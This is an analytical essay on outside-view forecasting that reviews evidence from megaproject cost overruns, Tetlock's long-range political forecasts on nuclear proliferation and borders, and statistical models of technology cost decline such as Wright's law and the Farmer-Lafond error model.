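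The fall from 38 to 5 percent probably exaggerates the benefit. Thirty-five of the 39 later projects were roads, which overran by only about 20 percent in Flyvbjerg's original data, while the earlier group was a broader mix of public procurement. Park also had to leave out canceled projects. And an uplift improves the forecast by raising the budget, so a project can no longer count as an overrun even if it costs the same as it would have before.

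The British success rate could be due to chance. If each project had an even chance of staying within budget, 24 or more of the 39 would do so about one time in ten. The American shortfall is much too large to be due to chance, and it resembles the overconfidence of the students who were 74 percent sure of finishing on time.

Individual projects also remained hard to predict. The British results ranged from 58 percent under budget to 176 percent over, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. Themsen (2019) found in *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* that a 23.6-billion-kroner program to replace Denmark's railway signals failed to meet its objectives even though its planners had used the method.

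### When rare cases dominate the average

Flyvbjerg and Budzier write that 20 to 30 past projects are typically enough to get started. Whether that is true depends on how extreme the worst cases are.

Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, collected data on 5,392 IT projects and could calculate the ratio of actual to estimated cost for 4,677 of them. The median was 1.0, so the typical project came in on budget. But the mean was 1.8, and the highest was 280, for a job budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000.

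For projects that cost more than twice their estimate, they found that the ratios fit a power law, a distribution in which very large values are rare but much more common than under a normal curve. Of these projects, the share with a ratio above x is:

(x / 2)^(−1.3)

This implies that about 12 percent of them cost more than 10 times the estimate, and about 0.6 percent more than 100 times. On the fitted curve, projects above 100 times account for about 31 percent of the group's average ratio, but a sample of 30 projects from this group has about a one in six chance of including at least one of them. Most samples of that size will therefore make the risk look smaller than it is. The expected size of the worst overrun also keeps growing with the sample, by a factor of about 35 when the sample is 100 times as large.

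Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that IT overruns have no average, because part of the tail of their distribution is so heavy that its mean would be infinite. That holds only if the tail has no upper limit, and real overruns are limited by how much money organizations have. In practice, though, the average of a modest sample is still a poor guide to the average of the next one.

A few enormous overruns hardly change percentiles such as the median or the level that a fifth of projects exceed, so the uplifts for those levels can still be useful. But Flyvbjerg also suggested in 2006 that an investor with many projects could budget for the median, since savings on some would offset overruns on others. This advice fails when a few overruns are enormous. If the investor's projects were IT projects of equal size, with ratios like those in this dataset, the portfolio would cost 80 percent more than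 its budget.

Among 962 IT projects, delays had a thinner tail than costs. Rail costs show a milder version of the problem. Flyvbjerg and Budzier found that the 80th-percentile cost overrun for rail projects was higher in a larger, newer dataset than in the 2004 data, so the 46 railways in the earlier sample had understated the risk of a large overrun.

### Are planners biased?

Critics doubt both the data and the usual explanation. Organizations decide whether to share their records, and 29 of the 367 firms that Flyvbjerg and colleagues asked for IT data agreed. The dataset also leaves out canceled projects. The researchers argue that both gaps make IT projects look safer than they are, because firms that track their costs and share the figures probably manage projects better. If they are right, which is plausible, uplifts calculated from such data are too small by an unknown amount.

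Love and several co-authors, whose work Cantarelli and colleagues review, blame overruns on complexity, uncertainty and honest error more than on bias. They point out that teams usually estimate the cost of large projects, so individual optimism may cancel out, and that some estimators are too pessimistic. They also argue that past records can't capture new kinds of surprises.

In 2006, Flyvbjerg had already answered the argument that forecasting errors are honest mistakes. If bad data and bad models were to blame, he wrote, the errors should average out near zero and shrink as methods improve. In 70 years of cost data, the errors had neither averaged out near zero nor shrunk.

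But his later IT data weaken the first half of this answer. The median error is zero while the average error is large, so an average far from zero doesn't prove that the typical planner is optimistic. Flyvbjerg and colleagues produced a similar pattern in a simulation with no optimistic planners. They gave each imaginary project 300 components, made one overrun by a random amount, and let the overrun spread to the components that depended on it.

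The lack of improvement is harder to attribute to honest error. Flyvbjerg attributes it partly to promoters deliberately submitting low estimates to win funding. To the extent he is right, the outside view has outperformed estimates that the promoters themselves did not believe. That is a good reason for a government to use it, but poor evidence that forecasts based on past records are more accurate than an honest attempt to reason about causes.

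### First-of-a-kind projects

Flyvbjerg claims that the outside view is most advantageous for projects that an organization or place has never attempted, because optimism is likely to be strongest there. He adds that most such projects use well-known technology. A city's first metro, for example, is new to the city, but other cities have built metros. He concedes that choosing a reference class is harder when the technology itself is unfamiliar, and that the method may then miss unprecedented outcomes.

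There is little data on how much novelty adds to cost overruns. A 2002 review for the British Treasury by the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald recommended a starting uplift to cost estimates of 44 percent for standard civil engineering projects and 66 percent for non-standard ones, which are innovative, unusual or especially complex. These figures came from three standard projects and 13 non-standard ones. The review attributed 9 percent of the non-standard projects' cost bias to innovation and 8 percent to technology, together about 11 of the 66 percentage points. It attributed 35 percent to inadequate business cases. These shares suggest that ordinary planning failures mattered more than novelty, but 13 projects can't establish that, and complexity and novelty are hard to separate.

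Fusion power is a more radical case because nobody has built a fusion power plant. Brown, Lux and Cowan, whose 2024 paper Cantarelli and colleagues discuss, therefore recommend estimating the cost of these plants from a reference class of other projects that were similarly novel and complex. This resembles Hanson's idea of collecting predictions of unprecedented events, because it groups cases by their novelty. Nobody can score the forecasts until someone finishes a plant.

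Even so, the proposal is reasonable for estimating costs. The builders of a fusion plant will still have to sign contracts, pour concrete and fit parts together, and records of other ambitious projects can show how far such work tends to exceed its budget. We can't use those records to predict whether the plant will generate power at a useful price or how quickly other builders would copy it, because they cover the spending and construction time of things people had already decided to build.

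## Expert forecasts of world politics, from one year to twenty-five

Experts on world politics mostly forecast events that other people will bring about, unlike students predicting their own essays or planners estimating the cost of their own railways, who have a stake in the answer. In 2010 a reader of *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* told Yudkowsky that focusing so much on homework and curriculum planning was something of a caricature. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had found that simple statistical models generally beat experts on politics and foreign affairs, and the reader thought this was a test of the outside view too. The reader granted that anyone reasoning about causes could have noticed big pressures such as the instability of the Soviet Union, but said that recognized experts had not used such insights well enough to do better on average.

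In some ways politics is the better test, because revolutions have no set deadline and a specialist can usually find causal reasons for several different outcomes.

Yudkowsky replied that he had not read Tetlock's book. He expected foreign-policy experts to do badly because they have little incentive to be right. He was more surprised that a simple model could have predicted something like Soviet instability, and said he would be very suspicious of a model built in retrospect. He also mentioned the well-known studies in which simple formulas beat doctors. As he understood them, those formulas add up the doctors' own ratings of each part of the problem. Somebody still has to examine the details of the case to supply the ratings, so the formulas' success does not clearly support the outside view.

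### Experts against simple rules

Tetlock's book, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), covers two decades of forecasts. He recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on political and economic trends, and asked them about countries and subjects inside and outside their specialties. A typical question was whether a country's economic growth over the next five years would speed up, slow down or stay about the same. They made about 28,000 predictions. Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, count 82,361, probably because most questions had three possible answers and they count each answer's probability separately.

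Tetlock compared the experts with several baselines, including chance, which he pictured as a chimpanzee throwing darts at the possible answers, and an extrapolation rule that always predicted more of the same. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, report that the average expert was slightly more accurate than chance and slightly less accurate than extrapolation. Formal statistical models did better than everyone.

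Tetlock found that experts' accuracy varied with their style of thinking. His "hedgehogs", who applied one big idea everywhere and were unusually confident, did clearly worse than chance. His "foxes", who drew on many ideas and doubted themselves more, did better than chance and, according to Gardner and Tetlock, sometimes beat extrapolation as well. The average hides this difference, and people often summarize the results as "experts do no better than chance". That summary has some basis, since Tschoegl and Armstrong note that when the possible outcomes were "better", "same" and "worse", forecasters frequently did worse than someone who gave each a one-in-three chance. But Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues reject it in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023) and complain that reviewers exaggerated how poorly the experts did.

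Random guessing is also an odd benchmark. Collins's *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* explains the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that Tetlock's hard questions and narrow answer options favored random guessing. The options excluded absurd forecasts, such as an economy growing by a million percent next year, so random guesses never looked absurd. Collins thinks the experts should be compared with extrapolation instead, and they did poorly against it. They also had trouble beating base rates, meaning how often an event occurs in a class of cases, when forecasting changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators.

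A rule that predicts "more of the same" has nothing to fit to past data, so Yudkowsky's suspicion of models built in retrospect does not apply to it. But the rule can never predict a turning point. It beats experts on average when turning points are rare and the experts can't identify them well enough to make up for their other mistakes. That was true of most of Tetlock's questions, and it is a good reason to distrust a confident pundit, but it is weaker evidence about a period in which turning points are common.

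Most of these forecasts covered five years or less. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, checked the common claim that experts' accuracy falls toward chance at five years and found a smaller drop than he had assumed. In a class published by Edge (2015), however, Tetlock said that on five-year questions it is very hard for anyone to do appreciably better than chance, and that those who manage it don't beat simple extrapolation.

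### Training people to use comparison classes

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence community, started a tournament in which five teams forecast political and economic events. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, signed up 2,400 volunteers, trained some of them and left others untrained for comparison. The team won by a wide margin. Collins reports in *Better forecasting* that the training took less than an hour a year. One version covered reference classes, base rates, statistical models and common biases, while another taught people to think through scenarios.

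Mellers and colleagues published early results in 2014, and Chang and colleagues published a longer analysis in 2016. Citing the 2016 paper, Tetlock and colleagues say that training improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percent. They attribute a gain of 25 to 40 percent to identifying superforecasters, the people who had been most accurate in earlier rounds.

The training taught several techniques together, so its overall effect does not show that reference classes improved accuracy. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that trained forecasters recorded which parts of the training they had used for each prediction. Predictions tended to be more accurate when forecasters had used "comparison classes", the project's name for reference classes, and less accurate when they had used "post-mortem analysis".

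This supports the outside view, but the forecasters chose when to use a comparison class, presumably most often when a good one was available. Questions with many close precedents are probably easier whatever the method. Likewise, people may turn to post-mortems when their forecasts have been going badly. To separate the effect of the method from the difficulty of the question, researchers would have to randomly assign which technique people use on each question.

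Muehlhauser reports that most of the forecasts also looked only one to six months ahead. Tetlock told the Edge class that superforecasters were about as accurate 400 days out as ordinary forecasters were 80 days out. The tournament did not ask about anything much further away than that. The project is good evidence that a brief lesson in base rates and probability helps people forecast the coming months. Someone who cites it to support a forecast for 2050 is assuming that the advantage holds at that range.

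### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

While collecting material for his book, Tetlock also asked a few people for forecasts 25 years ahead. These questions were never a priority, since hardly anyone expected forecasters to show skill that far out, and nobody could score the last of them until 2022.

Thirteen forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 judged how likely each country on a list was to officially declare that it had nuclear weapons, and confirm this with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Each list had 21 entries, from Pakistan and North Korea to Sweden, plus terrorist groups as a single entry. In 1997 the forecasters also answered 40 questions about whether a region would break away from a country or a border between countries would move. They spent about a minute on each country.

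Four of the 1988 forecasters and 11 of the 1997 group counted as experts on nuclear proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries. Nine of the 1997 group counted as experts on borders and secession. To qualify in 1997, a person had to have written articles or other analysis on the subject.

Over 25 years, nuclear status changed in 5 of 42 cases (12 percent) and borders changed in 9 of 40 (23 percent). Tetlock and colleagues compared the forecasters with two rules. The first gave every change a probability of zero. The second, the base-rate rule, gave every country on the list a probability equal to the share of listed countries that changed in that period.

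| Question | Share that changed | Brier score: no change | Brier score: base rate | Brier score: non-experts | Brier score: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
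| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The base-rate rule had an unfair advantage because it used the share of cases that actually changed, which nobody could have known in 1997. If that share is p, a forecaster who gives every case a probability of p gets an average Brier score of p × (1 − p), the best possible score for anyone who gives all the cases the same probability. For borders over 25 years, that is 0.225 × 0.775, or about 0.17.

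The proliferation experts still beat this rule at both 10 and 25 years. Averaged over the three periods, they scored 0.034, compared with 0.057 for non-experts and about 0.07 for the rule. Expertise made no difference on borders, where experts averaged 0.097 and non-experts 0.092, but both groups beat the rule's 0.13.

The proliferation experts outperformed non-experts mostly because they better distinguished countries that would declare themselves nuclear powers within 25 years from those that would not. Experts gave the first group an average probability of 0.72 and the second 0.09, while non-experts gave 0.52 and 0.13. When experts gave a probability above 50 percent, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for non-experts.

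One forecaster reasoned in 1997 that many states could build a nuclear bomb but that powerful forces deterred them. In South Asia and North Korea, the forecaster thought, international sanctions would not hold back nationalist passions. The forecaster wrote that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

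This is an inside view with specific dates, and it counts against the claim that forecasters should just find the base rate and stop there. Over twenty-five years, on important questions, people who knew something about the causes made better forecasts than the true base rate would have given. Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about this for years without any data on forecasts that far ahead.

### How strong was the base-rate rule?

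But the rule was also at a disadvantage because it gave Sweden and Pakistan the same probability, which no sensible user of reference classes would do.

As a rough calculation, consider a narrower class. Tetlock and colleagues name five countries with weapons programs under way: North Korea, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and Libya. India and Israel, which were only on the 1988 list, had already built bombs without declaring them. Suppose a forecaster gave each of these a 0.5 chance over 25 years and everyone else no chance. The 0.5 would apply to 12 of the 42 questions, and all five changes fall among those 12:

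(12 × 0.25 + 30 × 0) / 42 ≈ 0.07

This beats the study's base-rate rule and slightly beats the non-experts' 0.08, but not the experts' 0.05. The test also favors the reference-class forecast, because the class is easy to choose now that we know which countries tested weapons. Still, some of the inside view's apparent advantage may come from a better reference class.

Tetlock and colleagues similarly think four yes-or-no questions might be enough to reproduce the experts' forecasts: whether a country has an active program, whether it feels its existence is threatened, whether alliances or treaties could reassure it, and whether pressure or inducements could make it stop. Anyone could apply such a list mechanically, but writing it required knowing enough about why countries build bombs, which fits Hanson's view that inside and outside views form a continuum.

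A method that starts from the base rate and adjusts it according to what the forecasters seem to know also worked. With enough forecasters, it did best at 5 and 10 years, while a plain average of everyone's answers was slightly better at 25. Because this method also started from the true base rates, a real user would probably do a little worse.

### Why expertise helped with bombs and not with borders

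In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues reply to three political scientists' comments on their study. They accept much of Daniel Treisman's argument that expertise helps when causes are moderately regular. If causes are very regular, everyone gets the answer right, and if they are too irregular, nobody does. A country needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a bomb, and an expert can check for them. Borders move for many local reasons, and hardly anyone is an expert on secession in Sri Lanka, Nigeria, Iraq, Canada and Spain.

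Poast, in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, gives a simpler explanation. Nuclear weapons are a technical subject, so even people who follow the news about Iran's program will misread its progress and tend to overestimate how easy a bomb is to build. Border disputes are easier for outsiders to understand.

Etel Solingen, the third commentator, thought the generalists had relied too much on a theory popular at the time, which held that countries in a dangerous world will arm themselves if they can. To check this, the researchers looked at eight countries that were likely to arm according to the theory. Generalists gave higher probabilities than experts to six of them, including Saudi Arabia (0.14 against 0.06) and Taiwan (0.07 against 0.01), while experts gave slightly higher probabilities to Germany and Iran. So the experts also knew reasons why countries hold back,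 and a forecaster who knew only the reasons to arm could easily have done worse than one who knew nothing about the causes.

The answer also reports how accuracy changed as the forecast period lengthened. One measure is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a country that changes than to one that doesn't, where 0.5 is guessing. For proliferation, it fell from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25 for experts, and from 0.93 to 0.89 for non-experts. For borders, it fell from 0.86 to 0.75. Accuracy therefore need not fall sharply after a few years if the causes are stable and someone understands them.

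Treisman's account is plausible, but it is much easier to apply in hindsight. We now know, 25 years later, that the causes of proliferation stayed fairly regular. For a new technology, people would have to judge in advance whether its causes are regular enough for expertise to help, and they may disagree about that as much as they disagree about the forecast. The proliferation experts also had an easier task, because they were predicting the spread of a technology that was more than forty years old and was new only to the countries acquiring it, such as Pakistan.

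Poast's deeper complaint is that good theories make conditional predictions, while these studies score only yes-or-no outcomes. He cites John Mearsheimer, who predicted in 1990 that Europe would return to large-scale war if NATO dissolved. NATO expanded instead, and the Western and Central European powers stayed at peace with one another. Poast calls the forecast quite accurate on its own terms, which seems generous, since NATO never dissolved and the prediction was never tested. But he is right that conditional forecasts are often more useful, and the researchers agreed that their methods don't yet provide what policymakers need.

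### Three bomb programs and a coarse scale

The five changes in nuclear status come from only three countries, because both groups answered questions about Pakistan and North Korea. The significance tests count each country at each forecasting distance as a separate case, 126 in all, though Pakistan's nuclear tests in 1998 settled several of these at once. The significance tests therefore make the evidence look stronger than it is. If North Korea's government had collapsed in the 1990s, the experts' record would look noticeably worse.

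The researchers tested how fragile the result is by hypothetically changing some outcomes. When they counted Iran as also having built a bomb, the experts' lead grew slightly, because the experts had given Iran a 52 percent chance of building one. When they added Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya, the lead shrank but did not disappear. In their reply to the commentators, they say it would vanish quickly if nuclear weapons spread in a chain reaction through the Arab world and beyond.

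Forecasters could only give probabilities in steps of 0.1, with instructions to round down to zero if that was closer. As a result, 65 percent of all answers were zero. This hardly affects the Brier scores, but a 4 percent chance and a one-in-a-million chance were both recorded as zero, and people who argue about unprecedented events often disagree about which of the two is closer to the truth.

The researchers call their study small and exploratory. They value it mainly for starting a discussion of better studies, which they want believers and skeptics to design together.

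### Questions chosen for slow change

They also chose questions that gave forecasters a fair chance of success. A topic qualified only if change occurred in 5 to 25 percent of cases over 25 years. This is a reasonable way to test whether long-range forecasting skill exists, but it tends to exclude structural breaks, because a topic on which the rate of change suddenly multiplies would not qualify.

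The researchers asked about borders only in 1997, so their questions missed a large break, in which the Soviet Union split into 15 countries and Yugoslavia broke apart. Had they asked in 1988, the questions would have been a much harder test of both the experts and any base rate from earlier decades. The Soviet breakup also affected the nuclear questions. Ukraine and Kazakhstan became independent in 1991 with Soviet warheads on their territory. Both are on the 1997 list, but the 1988 form did not include them, so experts could not give a probability for either that year.

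The study's standard of good reasoning also assumes that nothing breaks. If an event has probability f in one period, and the risk stays the same in each of T periods, the chance that it happens at least once is:

1 − (1 − f)^T

If the risk stays constant, a country with a 20 percent chance of building a bomb in five years should have a 36 percent chance over ten years and a 67 percent chance over 25. Forecasters' answers fit this formula better than they fit simple addition, and the proliferation experts' answers came closest. Tetlock and colleagues treat this as a sign of clear thinking, but they also worry that it leaves the best forecasters more exposed if the risk suddenly changes.

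The 1997 group also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat, a question with almost no record to draw on because it had not happened since 1945. Proliferation experts gave it a 5 percent chance over ten years and the others gave it 13 percent. Nobody used one, so the experts scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, the experts would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73. For the next hundred years, the two groups' estimates were almost identical, at 40 and 42 percent. Because the groups agree so closely here, the experts' good record on Pakistan and North Korea gives us no reason to adjust either estimate.

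## Price and performance records of technologies

Companies, governments and market analysts have published yearly prices for dozens of products, some over several decades. Researchers in world politics mostly lack such records. With these price records, technology researchers can run thousands of backtests and measure how fast a forecasting rule's errors grow as it forecasts further ahead.

### The Performance Curve Database

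The main source of these records is the Performance Curve Database, which Béla Nagy and his collaborators built at the Santa Fe Institute. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues used series for 62 technologies from the database, including transistors, solar panels, beer, aluminum and many industrial chemicals. Each series covers 10 to 39 years. They included every series they could find that measured the same unit throughout and gave both cost and production for at least ten consecutive years.

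The units are imperfect because the products they count have changed over time. A transistor on a modern chip performs very differently from one sold separately decades ago, and television sets have improved in ways their prices do not reflect.

Researchers have mostly used the database to test two rules. Moore's law began as an observation about chips, but here it means that a technology's cost falls by the same percentage every year:

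cost = C × e^(−rt)

C is the starting cost, t is the number of years and r is the yearly rate of decline. Wright's law takes its name from Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of building aircraft in 1936. It holds that cost falls by the same percentage every time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles:

cost = C × Q^(−w)

Q is cumulative production and C is now the cost of the first unit. If w is 0.32, each doubling of Q cuts the unit cost by about 20 percent, because 2^(−0.32) is about 0.80.

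Both rules extend a trend, but Wright's law also includes a possible cause, since people may learn to make something more cheaply by making more of it. Comparing the two rules is therefore a modest test of whether considering causes improves a forecast.

### Why the two rules nearly tie

Nagy and his colleagues backtested six rules, including one in which cost depends on each year's output and others that combined several influences. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. A combination of the two fitted past data well but forecast so erratically that they dropped it. Forecast error varied about ten times as much between technologies as between the remaining rules.

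The square root of the forecast error, with error measured on a logarithmic scale, grew on average by about 0.025 with each additional year. For example, using data up to 2009, the researchers predicted that home solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they predicted 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

Sahal explained in 1979 why Moore's law and Wright's law are hard to tell apart. If cost falls at a steady rate r and cumulative production grows at a steady rate g, then cost also follows Wright's law, with an exponent w equal to r/g. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) found this pattern in 51 technologies. For solar modules, cost fell at a yearly rate of 0.121 and cumulative production grew at 0.318, which gives a w of 0.38, or a 23 percent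 fall in cost per doubling of cumulative production.

They also worked out why cumulative production grows so smoothly. A bad year reduces that year's output but hardly changes the total ever made. If production grows by about 10 percent a year, the growth of cumulative production varies only about 22 percent as much as the growth of yearly production. Wright's law again came out slightly ahead in their backtests, but its forecasts used the true production figures for the years being forecast, which a real forecaster would also have to predict.

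This near tie matters for forecasts of radical change because the two laws give different forecasts only when production stops growing steadily. If factories suddenly doubled their output much more often, Wright's law would predict a faster fall in cost, but Moore's law would not. Nagy and colleagues had too few such cases to decide between the two laws. It is also unclear how much production lowers costs, since lower costs can also raise production by increasing sales.

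### How wrong should a trend forecast be?

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, focused on Moore's law and asked how large its forecast errors should be. The simplest version of their model is a random walk with drift, in which the natural logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a fixed amount (the drift) plus a random shock. The shocks are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation K.

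The forecaster does not know the true drift, so they estimate it by averaging the last M yearly changes in log cost. To forecast T years ahead, they add T times this average to today's log cost. The forecast can miss for two reasons.

One is that new shocks will arrive. There will be T of them, each with variance K², and together they contribute:

K² × T

The other is that the forecaster has misjudged the drift. An average of M changes has an error variance of K²/M. The forecaster multiplies the average by T, which multiplies the variance by T²:

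K² × T²/M

Future shocks are independent of past ones, so the variances add up:

Error variance = K² × (T + T²/M)

Suppose K is 0.2, M is 20 and T is 10:

0.2² × (10 + 10²/20) = 0.04 × 15 = 0.60

The standard deviation is √0.60, or about 0.77. A 95 percent range extends 1.96 standard deviations, or 1.52, on either side of the forecast. These are logarithms, so 1.52 corresponds to a price ratio of e^1.52, or about 4.6. The true price should therefore fall within a factor of 4.6 of the forecast.

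If the product costs $100 today and its drift has been −0.1, a fall of just under 10 percent a year, the central forecast is $37 and the range runs from $8 to $168. The product has about a 10 percent chance of costing more in ten years than it does now. Because the forecaster also has to estimate K from the same 20 changes, the range should be slightly wider, with a factor of about 5.1.

Under the same model, extending the trend is more accurate on average than predicting no change only if the yearly drift is larger than K/√M. A no-change forecast avoids the error of estimating the drift but leaves out the drift itself, so its average squared error is K²T plus the square of the total drift. In this example the threshold is 0.2/√20, or about 0.045, so "no change" would be the better forecast for a product whose cost falls by less than about 4 percent a year.

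### Pooling errors from 53 technologies

A single technology, like a single tram project, is a weak test of a forecast range. Checking the formula requires many forecasts, but technologies differ greatly in how fast and how steadily they improve. These are some of the figures that Farmer and Lafond calculated:

| Technology | Years of data | Average yearly change in cost | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | −57% | 0.83 |
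| Transistors | 38 | −39% | 0.24 |
| Solar modules | 34 | −10% | 0.15 |
| Milk (US) | 79 | −2% | 0.02 |
| Crude oil | 23 | +1% | 0.07 |

To make the errors comparable, Farmer and Lafond divided each one by the technology's own K and by the square root of T + T²/M. If the model is right, the scaled errors for milk one year ahead and transistors 20 years ahead should come from the same distribution. This let them pool 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies. Each forecast used only five yearly changes and extended at most 20 years ahead.

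The errors grew as forecasts looked further ahead, as the formula predicts, but their mean square was about twice the predicted value. Farmer and Lafond attributed this to correlated noise. A year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another, so shocks cancel out less often. They added a parameter, θ, for the share of one year's shock that carries over into the next, and found that a value of 0.63 matched the errors.

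In the example above, this correction raises the error variance from 0.60 to about 1.08. The central forecast stays at $37, but the 95 percent range widens from $8–$168 to about $5–$281. The chance that the product will cost more in ten years than it does now rises from 10 to 17 percent.

The correction makes the test less impressive, because Farmer and Lafond chose a θ of 0.63 to fit the errors they were trying to explain. The overall width of the ranges is therefore partly fitted to the data. When they averaged θ over the individual technologies, they got about 0.25, which their tests rejected. A high θ may also be compensating for something else, such as trends that slowly change. Lafond and colleagues found that the best value in their own model depended on how much past data they used and how far ahead they forecast, which they took as a sign that the model was not quite right.

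Fitting one number, θ, could not have guaranteed the rest of the agreement between the formula and the data. With θ at 0.63, the formula roughly matched the errors at 20 different forecast horizons, and the pooled errors had the predicted distribution. Using up to 16 past changes instead of five reduced the errors about as much as the formula predicted. Because many of the forecasts overlap, the researchers compared the results with simulated data that overlapped in the same way. They found some bias only in forecasts more than 11 years ahead, where progress was slightly slower than predicted.

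This makes the method the best-validated outside view of technology. It estimates the trend from a technology's past record and the margin of error from a reference class of other technologies. Flyvbjerg's uplifts also use a distribution of past errors, but researchers have tested them on far fewer new cases.

Farmer and Lafond also forecast the future price of solar modules. The price was $0.82 per watt in 2013, and they expected it to keep falling by about 10 percent a year, which implies $0.30 in 2023. Their figures give a 95 percent range of roughly $0.07 to $1.26 for that year. Terzi and Nicoli (2026), in *From Sputnik to Starship*, give the actual 2023 price as $0.31, which is about $0.24 after adjusting for inflation since 2013. The central forecast was about a quarter higher than the inflation-adjusted price. That is a good result for a ten-year forecast, but the 95 percent range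 was so wide that the actual price was unlikely to fall outside it.

The formula is least informative about the fastest-improving technologies, because they also tended to have a larger K. For DNA sequencing, the simple version gives a ten-year range that extends about a thousandfold on either side of the central forecast. Even the top of that range is about three-quarters below today's price, so a forecaster would know that the price would fall but very little about how far.

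### Experts against models on energy costs

Experts know about factories under construction and designs still in the laboratory, which a price series leaves out. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested whether this knowledge improves forecasts. They compared ranges that experts had given researchers with ranges from four models based on Moore's and Wright's laws. Both sets of ranges were for the 2019 costs of six energy technologies, forecast at most ten years ahead.

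The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did. The models' central forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from one of the research centers involved. The experts did worse partly because they were overconfident and gave ranges that were too narrow, as did the students and planners in the earlier studies.

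For five of the six technologies, both the expert and the model forecasts were higher than the actual costs. Meng and colleagues suggest that government policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector. If so, the same causes affected the costs of several technologies at once, and the six results count as fewer than six independent tests. Meng and colleagues also warn against concluding that models generally beat experts.

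Experts were also too pessimistic about wind power. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that the experts surveyed in 2020 expected costs in 2050 to be half what a 2015 survey had predicted. But Farmer and Lafond report that American forecasts of nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Experts on technology therefore do not have one consistent bias that a forecaster could correct for.

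*Clean technology cost projections* (2025) reports that many projections for solar power and batteries are still too high. pv magazine describes a study in which about half of the cost projections for 2050 were about equal to current prices, and some forecasts for large solar plants were 30 percent above current prices. However, researchers have a reason to write about solar power and batteries because their prices fell surprisingly far. A review of equally confident projections for technologies that disappointed might find costs that were projected too low.

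### Launch costs since 1960

Rocket launch costs are a new series with a less regular history. Terzi and Nicoli collected data on 4,405 launches and found that the average cost of putting a kilogram into orbit fell from about $87,000 in 1960 to $3,868 in 2025, in 2024 dollars. Over the whole period, the cost fell 21 percent with each doubling of the total payload launched.

Launch costs did not fall steadily. They had dropped to about $20,000 per kilogram by the early 1970s. After the United States ended the Apollo program and retired the Saturn V rocket, they rose slightly and stayed roughly level until the early 1990s. By a rough calculation, extending the trend from 1960 to 1972 would have given a forecast of about $2,200 per kilogram for 1990. The actual cost was about nine times as high. With K at 0.2, the simple error formula would have given a range from about one-fourteenth of the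 forecast to about 14 times the forecast. That range would have included the actual cost, but it would have been too wide to be of much use to an engineer planning a satellite business.

Terzi and Nicoli also ran a backtest from 2015. They fitted Wright's law to the earlier data and tried several assumptions about how fast the total payload would grow. The best forecasts came from assuming that it would keep growing at its 30-year average rate, and they stayed within the margin of error until 2023. Every version tended to underestimate the fall in cost. Terzi and Nicoli found an abrupt acceleration in the series around 2010, when SpaceX introduced its Falcon 9 rocket, and they warn that any model calibrated on past data will perform poorly near such a break.

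### Technologies missing from the data

All of these tests use technologies that lasted long enough for someone to record their prices. A database that requires ten years of data would exclude a battery design abandoned after three. Lafond and colleagues took their series from published studies of falling costs and warn of a "strong sample bias".

Farmer and Lafond narrowed their sample further by dropping 13 of their 66 technologies that had not clearly improved, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and sugar. This was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but they based the choice on each technology's full record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. Their filter also compared each technology's estimated trend with the uncertainty in that estimate, so it tended to remove technologies for which a forecast of no change would have been about as good as one that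 extended the trend.

Removing half of the technologies at random, as a check on the results, left much the same pattern. This shows that a few unusual series did not produce it. The check can't show what would happen if the data included failures, because the remaining technologies are all successes.

Early failures could matter a lot to someone forecasting a young technology. In the example with K at 0.2, the simple formula gives about a 65 percent chance that the price will at least halve within ten years. Suppose that 40 percent of such technologies disappear before then and the rest follow the formula. The chance that the product will still be on sale at half the price or less is then only 39 percent. The 40 percent figure is invented, and the real one cannot be estimated from the database.

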